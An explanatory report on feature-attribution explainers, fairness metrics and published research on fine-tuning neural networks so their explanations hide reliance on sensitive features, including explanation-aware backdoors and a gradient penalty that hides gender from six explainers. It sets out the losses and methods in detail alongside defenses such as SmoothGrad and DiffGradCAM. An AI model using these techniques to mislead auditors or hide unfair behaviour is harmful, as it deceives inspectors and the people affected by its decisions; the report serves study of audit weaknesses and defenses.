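# Training neural networks to hide unfairness from several explanation methods

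## What feature-importance explanations measure and why they are used to check fairness

Feature-importance explanations score how much each input to a machine-learning model mattered to one of its outputs. They belong to explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make complex models understandable to the people who build them, regulate them or are affected by their decisions. A model for consumer loans might take in forty facts about an applicant, such as income, debts, occupation and gender, and estimate the chance of repayment. If the model is a neural network, nobody can tell from its weights why it gave that estimate. An *explainer* is a method that takes the trained model and one applicant's data and gives each input, or *feature*, a score for that prediction, called its *attribution*.

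Developers use these scores to find bugs, scientists use them to look for patterns in data, and inspectors use them to check whether a model is fair. Race, gender and age are *sensitive features*, meaning that decisions should not depend on them. Suppose a lender's model has gender among its forty features, and an inspector wants to know whether the model discriminates. The inspector runs an explainer on a few thousand past applications, adds up the size of each feature's attributions and ranks the features. The inspector asks the lender for an explanation if gender ranks near the top, and concludes that the model is fair if it ranks near the bottom.

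Some people conclude that a model is fair when a sensitive feature, such as gender, has low attribution. *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, by Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, describes this check as a common suggestion, then challenges it with retrained networks that hide a sensitive feature from six explanation methods at once. The check assumes that low attribution means the model makes little use of gender, and that a model that makes little use of gender is fair. Both assumptions can be false, because a model can rely heavily on gender despite a low attribution, and can treat women worse without using gender at all.

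### How an explainer scores a feature

In this report, $f(x)$ is the model's output for an applicant with features $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. A category such as gender is encoded as a number, say 0 or 1, but the network also accepts any value in between. The formulas follow *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), which puts the main explainers into one notation.

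The simplest explainer is the gradient,

$$\phi_i=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

often with the sign dropped. It measures how fast the output would move if feature $i$ alone moved by a tiny amount. Its blind spot is flat ground: a feature can have shifted the output a great deal and still get a gradient near zero, because the function has levelled off by the time it reaches $x$. For a yes-or-no feature this is a serious gap. Nobody's recorded gender changes by 0.01, and the slope at 0 leaves open what the model does at 1.

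Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's value, $\phi_i = x_i\,\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. This would be the feature's contribution if the slope at $x$ stayed the same as the feature's value went to zero, which is true of linear models but few others. The method is awkward for audits because a feature whose value is 0 always gets an attribution of 0. If the lender codes women as 0 and does not rescale, gender gets an attribution of 0 in every woman's explanation.

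Integrated gradients deal with the flat-ground problem by collecting slopes along a whole route. The user picks a *baseline* $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing in particular" (all zeros, or an average applicant), and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The question is how much of the difference between this applicant's score and the baseline's score belongs to feature $i$. The attributions add up to exactly that difference, a property called completeness, and the proof is short. Let $u(\alpha)=f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$ be the output along the line. By the chain rule, $u'(\alpha)$ is the sum over features of $(x_i-x'_i)$ times the partial derivative at that point. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives $u(1)-u(0)$ on one side and the sum of the attributions on the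 other, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i=f(x)-f(x').$$

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. If someone pushes gender's share towards zero while the model's scores at the input and the baseline stay the same, that share must move to other features. The division also depends on the baseline, as a two-feature example from Sarpong and Commey shows. Take $f=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. With baseline $(0,0)$ each feature gets $\tfrac12$, while with baseline $(1,0)$ the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1. If the first feature were gender, changing the baseline would reduce its share from half to zero without any change to the model.

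Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient is computed. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive signals and block negative ones. When the gradient travels backwards through such a network, it normally passes through the units that were active. Guided backpropagation also discards the negative part of the gradient at every unit, which leaves only the features that push activations up. It is hard to say exactly what the resulting scores measure. Sarpong and Commey also report an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which replacing an image classifier's weights with random numbers left the method's pictures looking much the same. Scores that barely depend on the weights are poor evidence about a particular model, whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

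Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the output $f(x)$ as a quantity of "relevance" and hands it back through the network layer by layer, so that every layer's total stays the same. In the basic rule, unit $i$ receives

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j ,$$

that is, each unit $j$ in the layer above splits its relevance among the units below in proportion to what they fed into it. The underlying question is an accountant's one: where did the output come from? For some networks the answer is nothing new. If the units are of the kind just described and have no constant terms, a common variant of the rule reduces to gradient times input.

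Grad-CAM is for images. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each recording where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and draws the map

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The map is a heatmap of the regions that counted in favour of the class, much blurrier than the pixels themselves.

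All the methods so far require access to the model's parameters, because they differentiate the model or, in the case of relevance propagation, run a similar backward pass through its weights. The other family of methods treats the model as a black box, altering the input and measuring how the output changes.

LIME is the plainest member. It makes many altered copies of one applicant, each with some features kept and others replaced, and collects the model's output on every copy. Then it fits a simple model $s$, usually linear with few terms, to those outputs:

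$$\min_s\;\sum_z\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z)-s(z)\big)^2+\Omega(s).$$

Here $z$ marks which features a copy $x_z$ keeps, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The simple model $s$ is called a *surrogate*, and its coefficients are the attributions. LIME searches for the surrogate that best imitates the original model near this applicant.

SHAP borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. The players are now the features. For a set $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from reference data. Then

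$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

In words: reveal the applicant's features one at a time in random order, and $\phi_i$ is the average change in the expected output at the moment feature $i$ appears. An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets, which is generally out of reach beyond about twenty features. KernelSHAP gets round this by sampling subsets and fitting a linear surrogate as LIME does, with no complexity penalty and with the weight

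$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

on a subset of size $|z|$. With these weights and all the subsets, the regression returns the Shapley values exactly. With a sample it returns an estimate.

There is a second method under the SHAP name, and confusing the two is easy. Expected gradients are integrated gradients averaged over many baselines drawn from the data:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\!\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

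This version differentiates the model, and Dimanov and colleagues used it for the SHAP column of their experiment. LIME is therefore the only one of their six explainers that works by querying the model.

The two families differ in the inputs they use as well as in the access they need. Real applicants lie on or near a thin surface within the space of possible inputs, called the *data manifold*, because income correlates with tax paid, and age with years of employment. A copy that combines one person's income with another person's tax bill is an *off-manifold point*, which the model accepts even though no real application would look like it. LIME and KernelSHAP rely on such copies, while the plain gradient is computed at the real applicant. Integrated and expected gradients fall in between, since they take derivatives along a line that may pass through off-manifold points. Training does little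 to constrain a model's behaviour off the manifold, so whoever builds the model can choose that behaviour fairly freely.

### What counts as fair

None of these scores measures fairness. The usual fairness measures compare what happens to two groups of people. We can define them with an invented example in which a lender decides on loan applications from ten men and ten women. In each group, six would repay and four would default.

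| | Would repay: approved | Would repay: refused | Would default: approved | Would default: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Women | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Here $\hat Y=1$ means that the lender approves an applicant, $Y=1$ means that the applicant would repay, and $A$ is the applicant's gender. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) defines demographic parity as equal approval rates, $P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b)$. The lender approves 80% of the men and 40% of the women, so the gap is 40 percentage points. Disparate impact is based on the ratio of these rates. Dimanov and colleagues divide the disadvantaged group's rate by the privileged group's and subtract 1, so zero means parity. In this example, the result is $0.4/0.8-1=-0.5$.

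Equal opportunity requires creditworthy applicants to be approved at the same rate in both groups: $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=b)$. The lender fails this test because it approves all six creditworthy men but only four of the six creditworthy women. Equal accuracy requires the model to be right equally often for both groups, and the lender passes, with eight correct decisions out of ten for each. However, its errors with men are loans to people who default, while its errors with women are rejections of people who would have paid.

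Dimanov and colleagues report two further metrics. Equal odds requires equal opportunity and also requires the model to refuse the same share of would-be defaulters in both groups (here it refuses 50% of the men who would default and 100% of the women who would). The Theil index is an entropy-based measure of inequality between groups. Fairness metrics can conflict. When the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity, equal odds and calibration (a score of 70% means a 70% chance of repayment in every group) cannot all hold. Anyone who calls a model unfair therefore needs to specify the metric.

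The formulas use decisions, outcomes and group membership, but not the model's inputs. The lender could delete the gender column, retrain, and get the same table, because other columns carry the same information. Dimanov and colleagues note that a marital status of "husband" or "wife" reveals gender, and Popoola and Sheppard note that occupation can indicate gender and postcode can indicate race. A model that penalises an occupation held mostly by women also penalises women, even if gender is not one of its inputs.

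Dimanov and colleagues built a toy example to show how unfair a model can be even when its gradient with respect to a protected feature is zero everywhere. The model has two features, one continuous and one for age group (young or mature), and its output does not vary with age group. The data contain one young person and four mature people, and the model's only mistake is to refuse the young person, who deserved a good outcome. Equal opportunity fails as badly as it can, with 0 of 1 deserving young people accepted against 2 of 2 deserving mature people. Equal accuracy fails just as badly, with 0 of 1 young people classified correctly against 4 of 4 mature people. The gap in demographic parity starts at 50 points and approaches 100 as one adds more successful mature people to the data. With only one young person, the example shows that such extreme unfairness is possible, not that it is common.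 That possibility is enough to make it unsafe for an inspector to infer that a model is fair because age group has no importance.

The explainers are correct in this toy case. If $f$ does not depend on a feature, the gradient for that feature is zero, and so are its integrated gradients and Shapley value as defined above, which is what most people would want from an explainer. The mistake is to read the low score, which describes the function, as a description of outcomes.

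The standard version of SHAP, which KernelSHAP uses by default, fills in missing features from reference data regardless of the known values. A conditional variant instead averages only over people who share those values, $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. Suppose a model approves everyone in occupation 1 and nobody in occupation 0, half the applicants are in each, and occupation matches gender perfectly. For an approved applicant, the standard version gives occupation $\tfrac12$ and gender 0, while the conditional version gives them $\tfrac14$ each because gender reveals occupation. The conditional version could help catch proxies, but it also credits gender in a model that never reads it. Sarpong and Commey cite Janzing and colleagues' objection that this version confuses association with causation.

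### Who might mislead the inspector, and how

Lenders and credit agencies in the European Union have to explain their automated decisions. The leading case concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, an Austrian mobile operator turned a customer down because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In its judgment of 27 February 2025, reproduced by the legal archive BAILII, the Court found "a genuine right to an explanation" of such decisions in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data-protection law. The company must explain in plain language the procedure and principles it actually applied, and a complex formula is not enough. The Court prescribed no technical method. It suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change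 in her data would have changed the result, which is closer to a *flip test* (changing only the sensitive feature to see whether the decision changes) than to a table of attributions. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests. The case is also relevant to fairness checks. A court-appointed expert listed what the company ought to disclose, and included sex among the personal data used in the score. The Vienna court also saw clear signs that the company had given the customer false information, which showed very good credit standing when the actual profiling had marked her as not creditworthy.

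In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) base their argument on the point that the party required to explain a decision has something to lose from the explanation. In a cooperative setting, such as a team debugging its own model, everybody wants the explanation to be informative. In an adversarial setting, interests diverge. When a bank refuses an applicant, she wants grounds to contest the decision, but the bank wants a decision that nobody can contest. The bank typically both builds the system and supplies the explanation. The recipient may be the applicant or an outside examiner acting for her. There is some evidence that doctored explanations benefit those who supply them. In a user study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, people trusted a model less when its explanation included gender or race and more when it included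 features relevant to the field.

The adversary is the lender, which holds the training data, sets the training objective and chooses the final parameters. It wants the explanations to stop showing gender as important, while the model keeps its accuracy and most of its decisions. In many real arrangements the lender would also choose the explainer and the baseline, but retraining attacks don't require this. They work even when someone else runs a standard explainer honestly.

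Inspectors have different levels of access to the model. With the least access, an inspector receives explanations from the lender through a remote interface and has to accept them as given. An inspector who can query the model can run LIME or KernelSHAP independently, and one who has the parameters can run every explainer above. Even an inspector with the parameters usually lacks the model as it was before the lender altered it, and so has nothing to compare the explanations with.

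There are several places at which a cheat can intervene. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, sort attacks by what the attacker changes. Somebody can change the input, replacing $x$ by a nearly identical $x'$ such that

$$f(x)\approx f(x')\quad\text{but}\quad\phi(f,x)\neq\phi(f,x').$$

Much of the early work altered the inputs, producing images whose heatmaps change sharply although the picture looks the same. This method works poorly for a lender trying to hide unfairness, because an inspector who chooses applications from the lender's genuine records will not see doctored ones.

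The lender can also leave the model unchanged and manipulate what the inspector receives. It can publish a simpler set of rules that closely imitates the model but leaves gender out, or select the data on which the inspector computes the attributions. *SoK* (2023), a review of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact, describes an audit in which only the model's owner holds the data and passes samples to the auditor. The owner can hide the influence of a sensitive feature by choosing which samples to pass on. Researchers call such practices *fairwashing*, a term for any way of making an unfair model look fair.

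Or the lender can change the model. In *model manipulation* the parameters move from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ so that, for all the inputs in question,

$$f_{\theta'}(x)\approx f_\theta(x)\quad\text{but}\quad\phi(f_{\theta'},x)\neq\phi(f_\theta,x).$$

The inspector can now pick the applicants, run the explainer and check the arithmetic, and still get a misleading ranking. To hide gender, the lender needs only one component of $\phi$, the attribution of the sensitive feature, to fall far below its old value. Neither condition involves a fairness metric, so a model that satisfies both may be more unfair than before, less unfair, or about the same.

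## Fine-tuning image classifiers to change their heatmaps

Researchers first demonstrated model manipulation on photographs. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) took networks that could name the main object in a picture and trained them a little further, until their heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture but most of their answers were still right. Heo and colleagues were motivated by fairness. They imagined a developer who discovers that an income-prediction model relies on race and, instead of fixing the model, retrains it so that the regulator's explainer no longer shows race.

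Their method is *fine-tuning*, which means continuing the training of a finished network, usually in small steps. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a classification loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. Heo and colleagues added a second term:

$$\mathcal L(w)=\mathcal L_C(\mathcal D;w)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_F(\mathcal D_{\text{fool}};w,w_0).$$

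Here $w$ are the current weights and $w_0$ the original ones. $\mathcal L_C$ is the classification loss on the training images $\mathcal D$. $\mathcal L_F$ is an *explanation loss*, which grows as the heatmaps on the images $\mathcal D_{\text{fool}}$ depart from what the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the attacker will give up to get those heatmaps. The approach works because a heatmap is a function of the weights. If that function is differentiable, the training software can compute how a small change in each weight would alter the heatmap, as it does for the classification loss, and adjust the weights to reduce the weighted sum of the two losses.

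### Passive and active fooling

*Passive fooling* makes heatmaps uninformative. Heo and colleagues tried three penalties. The simplest, location fooling, pulls every heatmap towards a fixed picture, whatever the photograph shows:

$$\mathcal L_F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1d\,\lVert h_i(w)-m\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $h_i(w)$ is the heatmap for the correct class of image $i$, $d$ is the number of cells in it, and $m$ is a mask with 1 wherever the attacker wants heat and 0 elsewhere. The mask used was a frame around the edge of the image, where there is rarely anything of interest. Top-k fooling reduces the total heat on the cells that ranked in the top $k$% for the original network towards zero, but doesn't constrain where the heat goes instead. Centre-mass fooling moves the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position.

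Location fooling can be applied directly to tabular personal data, using a mask that is zero for the sensitive features. Heo and colleagues tried this on Adult, a standard set of census records for predicting income. They trained a network with eight convolution layers, and relevance propagation gave race and sex high importance. After fine-tuning with a mask that was zero for both features, the network had essentially the same accuracy, but its attributions no longer revealed the bias. This is a small version of the lender's trick from the previous section, but the evidence is one example with one explanation method. They did not measure any gap between groups, so the example doesn't show how unfair the network was before or after fine-tuning.

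*Active fooling* makes heatmaps false in a chosen way, by swapping those of two classes. The penalty has two halves:

$$\mathcal L_F=\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1d\Big(\lVert h_i^{c_1}(w)-h_i^{c_2}(w_0)\rVert_2^2+\lVert h_i^{c_2}(w)-h_i^{c_1}(w_0)\rVert_2^2\Big).$$

The classes $c_1$ and $c_2$ were African elephants and fire engines. The first half of the penalty pulls the new elephant heatmap towards the old fire-engine heatmap, and the second half does the reverse. The penalty needs pictures that contain both, so Heo and colleagues made 1,300 two-by-two collages of elephants and fire engines and kept back 200 for testing. They varied the positions to stop the network from memorising them. They still computed the classification loss on ordinary photographs, and they regarded this separation as the key to preserving accuracy.

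All the main experiments used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and the pretrained networks VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. Heo and colleagues used penalties that targeted either Grad-CAM or relevance propagation. They also checked the simple gradient, whose maps were too noisy to serve as a target. To make the three explanation methods comparable, they computed relevance and gradients near the end of the network, where Grad-CAM works, rather than at the pixels.

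Heo and colleagues report that the fine-tuning lowered top-1 accuracy (how often the network's first guess is right) by around 2 percentage points and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among its five best guesses) by around 1 point. The drop varied a good deal across the 24 manipulated networks. Location fooling aimed at relevance propagation lowered ResNet50's top-1 accuracy from 76.1% to 73.0%, while active fooling aimed at Grad-CAM lowered it by only 0.2 points. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar outputs. If a network gets 5% of images newly wrong and 3% newly right, its accuracy falls by only 2 points, although 8% of its answers have changed. Heo and colleagues didn't report the share of answers that changed.

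### How far the fooling spread

Heo and colleagues counted a heatmap as fooled if the penalty for that test image, or a closely related quantity, fell within a set range. The *fooling success rate* is the share of images that qualify, out of 10,000 for passive fooling. They chose the ranges by hand after watching how the heatmaps changed during training, and some are generous. Under centre-mass fooling, a heatmap qualified if its centre had moved by a tenth of the image's diagonal. Under location fooling, the squared error against the frame had to be at most 0.2. The frame covers 24/49 of the picture, so if heatmap values run from 0 to 1, a featureless grey map can already reach an error of 0.25.

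The results for location fooling show how unevenly an attack on one explainer misleads another, an effect known as *transfer*:

| Network | Attack aimed at | Success on Grad-CAM | Success on relevance propagation | Success on simple gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| VGG19 | Relevance propagation | 0.8% | 87.5% | 66.8% |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
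| ResNet50 | Relevance propagation | 42.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 81.8% | 0.4% | 92.1% |
| DenseNet121 | Relevance propagation | 35.7% | 26.6% | 88.2% |

An inspector who ran all three explainers on the first of these networks would have seen that Grad-CAM's heatmaps differed from those of the other two. Averaged across the three kinds of passive fooling and the three networks, attacks on relevance propagation also succeeded on the two explainers they did not target in 46% of cases, compared with 14% for attacks on Grad-CAM. The rate varied widely, however. On VGG19, location fooling aimed at relevance propagation succeeded on the simple gradient two times in three but almost never on Grad-CAM.

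The DenseNet121 rows look odd because both attacks did better on the simple gradient than on the explainer they targeted. Heo and colleagues did not report success rates for the original networks. Some of DenseNet121's simple-gradient maps may have met the location threshold before the attack, in which case the 92.1% would overstate the transfer.

The success of active fooling depended heavily on the network. On VGG19, an attack aimed at relevance propagation swapped the elephant and fire-engine heatmaps in about 95% of the test collages, and did the same to Grad-CAM. On ResNet50, the same attack swapped the relevance propagation heatmaps in about a third of the collages, but the Grad-CAM heatmaps in 90.5% for elephants and 75% for fire engines. On DenseNet121, the attacks almost never worked by this measure, although some heatmaps visibly spread across both objects. Heo and colleagues concluded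 that the loss of accuracy did not fall on the two swapped classes. But by their own figures, VGG19's accuracy on fire engines dropped from 94% to 78% after the attack on relevance propagation, which is eight more mistakes on the 50 fire engines in the validation set.

To explain why fooling transfers between explainers, Heo and colleagues pointed out that all three use gradients of some kind, so a change that disturbs one is likely to disturb the others. They could not explain why the effect was so uneven. A later section discusses what transfer implies for an inspector who finds that several explainers agree.

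### Whether the network changed its mind

Fine-tuning may have taught the network to recognise objects from different parts of the picture, in which case the new heatmaps would be accurate. Heo and colleagues tested this possibility by removing parts of an image step by step and recording how quickly the network's score for its predicted class fell. If a heatmap correctly marks the regions the network relies on, removing the hottest regions first should make the score fall quickly.

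They tested DenseNet121 on 10,000 images before and after top-k fooling aimed at Grad-CAM, removing image regions in the order given by the original heatmap, in the order given by the fooled heatmap, or at random. When they followed the original heatmap, the two networks' scores fell almost identically. When they followed the fooled heatmap, both networks' scores fell more slowly than under random removal. The manipulated network evidently still relied on the regions that the original network had used, and its new heatmap was worse than random order at identifying them.

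That is good evidence for one network under one kind of attack, but Heo and colleagues published no such curves for the others. The test also has a weakness, because a photograph with pieces missing lies off the data manifold, where the fine-tuning did little to constrain the network's behaviour. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) chose not to use removal tests in their study of passive fooling. They argued that such tests measure sensitivity to altered pixels, whereas passive fooling manipulates activations inside the network.

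Heo and colleagues also looked for an easy way to expose or undo the manipulation. They added random noise to the weights, which can reveal a fragile solution. As the noise grew, a fooled ResNet50 lost accuracy at about the same rate as the original, and its heatmaps stayed manipulated. Starting from a network trained to withstand doctored images did not help either, because location fooling still moved its Grad-CAM maps to the frame.

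### Averaging over nearby points

One explainer held up much better. SmoothGrad makes many noisy copies of the input and averages the gradients:

$$\phi_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i},$$

where each $\varepsilon_k$ is a fresh draw of random noise. Heo and colleagues tried location fooling on VGG19 and watched the SmoothGrad maps as training went on. By the time the maps looked convincingly wrong, the network had lost around 10 points of top-5 accuracy, roughly ten times the usual price.

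A small calculation shows why averaging should help. Suppose the attacker adds a ripple $a\sin(bx_i)$ to the model's output. The output moves by at most $a$, but the slope can change by as much as $ab$. A ripple that is very low and very rapid therefore leaves the decisions alone and changes the gradient by any amount the attacker likes. Averaging over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the ripple's slope by $e^{-b^2\sigma^2/2}$, which wipes out rapid ripples. The most that any ripple of height $a$ can now add to the averaged slope is $a/(\sigma\sqrt e)$, or about $0.6\,a/\sigma$. To get more, the attacker must raise $a$, and that means changing the outputs. (A later section gives the geometric argument for why gradients are so easy to change in the first place.)

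SmoothGrad's protection has limits. The calculation assumes that the attacker wants to keep the outputs steady on the noisy copies as well as on the real input, but the attacker may not care about the copies, since nobody makes decisions about them. The experiment covered only one network and one kind of fooling, and success was judged by eye. The penalty also seems to have been applied to the plain gradient rather than to SmoothGrad, so an attacker who targeted SmoothGrad directly might fool it more easily.

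### Backdoors, and attempts to catch them

A *backdoor*, an idea from computer security, is a rule hidden in a model that takes effect only when the input carries a certain mark, the trigger. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) combined backdoors with an explanation loss. They fine-tuned a classifier of tiny photographs so that a white square covering 1.6% of the image would cause one of three effects. In the first, only the heatmap changes. In the second, called a red herring, the label changes and a false heatmap draws attention away from the cause. In the third, called full disguise, the label changes but the heatmap stays as it would have been without the trigger.

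Full disguise produced the attacker's label on at least 99.8% of the triggered images, and accuracy on clean images stayed within about one percentage point of the original 91.9%. It also defeated SentiNet, a defence that uses Grad-CAM to find triggers. Using SentiNet's measurements, a simple classifier could tell triggered from clean images with at least 97% accuracy for ordinary backdoors, but at most 66.4% for disguised ones. Guessing would score 50%. In a published variant mentioned by Baniecki and Biecek, the manipulated network gives false Grad-CAM maps by default, and the trigger brings back the original ones.

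Using these backdoors to fool one explainer generally did not fool the others, apart from a mild tendency to transfer between Grad-CAM and a propagation-based method. Noppel and colleagues suggested that a consensus of different explainers might therefore serve as a defence. They added that an attacker could include several explainers in the loss at once, but left that experiment to others. The conference version, *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, reports the measured distance between actual and intended heatmaps instead of a fooling success rate like the one in the 2019 study, because they considered that rate's thresholds subjective.

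*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2024) describes a simple defence against these backdoors. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages and multipliers stored during training. The defence discards these stored numbers at test time and rescales each batch of images by its own statistics. Against the heatmap-only attack on Grad-CAM, this cut the error in the triggered heatmaps from 0.33 to 0.05, while accuracy on those images fell from 89% to 85%. For the plain gradient, accuracy fell more, from 82% to 73%. The defence can't be used on networks without such layers, where the same attacks also succeed. It is also untested against manipulation that needs no trigger, which is the kind an unfair lender would use.

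Fine-tuning can also manipulate explanations other than heatmaps. To find out what a unit inside a network responds to, researchers often synthesise an image that activates it as strongly as possible. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned networks so that this search ends at an image the attacker chose. They changed the unit's response only in the region of artificial images that the search passes through, and trained the network to keep its old responses to real photographs. Work on models that link images with text has started with changes to the input. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) demonstrates targeted changes to the heatmaps of CLIP, a widely used model of this type, while preserving its predictions.

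The most specific recent proposal for resisting passive fooling starts from a gap between what a network decides and what Grad-CAM measures. An image classifier computes a raw score $y_c$, or *logit*, for each class, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same quantity $s(x)$ to every logit has no effect on them:

$$\frac{e^{y_c+s}}{\sum_j e^{y_j+s}}=\frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}} .$$

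Grad-CAM, however, differentiates one logit, and that gradient changes by the gradient of $s$. An attacker can therefore use $s$ to change the heatmap without changing any predictions. Piland and colleagues' DiffGradCAM prevents this by differentiating $y_c$ minus the average of the other logits, so that $s$ cancels.

They fine-tuned four ImageNet networks to push the heat in their heatmaps to the image's edges, then measured how much each kind of heatmap changed, using mean squared difference. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM changed by 0.232 and the new map by 0.057. On Inception-v3, the figures were 0.255 and 0.040. The new map showed no gain on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent design (0.111 against 0.115). Grad-CAM++, an older variant, was already quite steady on three of the four networks.

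In untampered networks, the new map and ordinary Grad-CAM are almost identical, with a difference below 0.001. This suggests that an inspector without the original model could compute both maps and investigate further if they differ. A companion study, *Divisive Decisions* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025), subtracted the wrong-class heatmap from the right-class one in deliberately fooled networks. In a chest X-ray, the heat moved back from the edges to a medical device and its wires, and in faces it moved from the chin and hair to the eyes. These results come from a handful of images judged by eye, and a plausible heatmap may not be correct.

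Neither study tested its map against an adaptive attack, one designed by someone who knows which defence is in use. The difference between logits is as differentiable as a single logit, so an attacker could include it in the explanation loss. The defence also requires at least two logits to compare, and a loan model often has a single output, the chance of repayment.

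## Hiding a sensitive feature from six explainers at once

Heo and colleagues' test on personal records covered one network and one explainer. Dimanov and colleagues ran a much fuller test in 2020. They retrained networks that predict outcomes such as a person's income or chance of reoffending, targeting one sensitive feature at a time with a penalty on how steeply the network's loss changes with that feature. Although the penalty involves a single gradient, targeting gender in the Adult census records moved it almost to the bottom of the rankings from all six explainers they tried.

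### From two aims to one objective

The attacker has a trained network $f_\theta$ and wants new parameters $\theta'$ that leave the output for every person $x^{(i)}$ about the same and shrink the attribution of the chosen feature $j$. To build the second aim into the training objective, the attacker needs a penalty that training software can differentiate. An attribution from LIME is awkward for this purpose, because LIME draws random copies and fits a new surrogate for every person. Dimanov and colleagues penalised a slope instead:

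$$L'=L+\frac{\alpha}{n}\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial X_j}\right\rVert_1=L+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial X_{ij}}\right| .$$

Here $X$ is the training data, with a row for each of $n$ people and a column for each feature, and $X_j$ is the sensitive feature's column. $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which for each person is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer. A person's loss depends only on that person's row, so $\partial L/\partial X_{ij}$ is the rate at which person $i$'s loss changes with their recorded gender. The L1 norm sums the absolute values of these rates, dividing by $n$ turns the sum into an average, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the average gets relative to accuracy.

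The loss $L$ keeps the decisions similar only indirectly, because it compares the retrained network's outputs with the true labels, not with the original network's outputs. The decisions stay similar mostly because retraining starts from the old weights and lasts only 100 steps. Even so, on the Adult dataset the retrained networks disagreed with the originals about roughly one person in ten. An attacker who wanted a closer copy could train against the original outputs instead.

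The penalty is easier to understand after one application of the chain rule. Suppose there are two possible outcomes. Let $p$ be the network's probability of the good one, $y$ the true label (1 or 0), and $z$ the difference between the two logits, so that $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. One person's loss is $\ell=-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to $z$ is $p-y$, and therefore

$$\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_j}\right|=|p-y|\cdot\left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_j}\right| .$$

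The factor $|p-y|$ is the gap between the network's score and the actual outcome. For someone who repaid a loan, it is 0.01 if the network scored them at 0.99 and 0.5 if it scored them at 0.5. The penalty therefore weighs most heavily on people the network gets wrong or is unsure about, and gender could most easily change the decision in the unsure cases.

The simplest explainer reports the slope of the probability, $\partial p/\partial x_j=p(1-p)\,\partial z/\partial x_j$. If $p_y$ is the probability given to the right answer, then $|p-y|=1-p_y$ and $p(1-p)=p_y(1-p_y)$, which gives

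$$\left|\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j}\right|=p_y\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_j}\right|\le\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_j}\right| .$$

When the penalised slope is close to zero, the explainer's slope is at least as close. This isn't guaranteed if an inspector differentiates $z$ instead of $p$. For example, for a person scored at 0.99 who repaid, the slope of $z$ is a hundred times the penalised slope.

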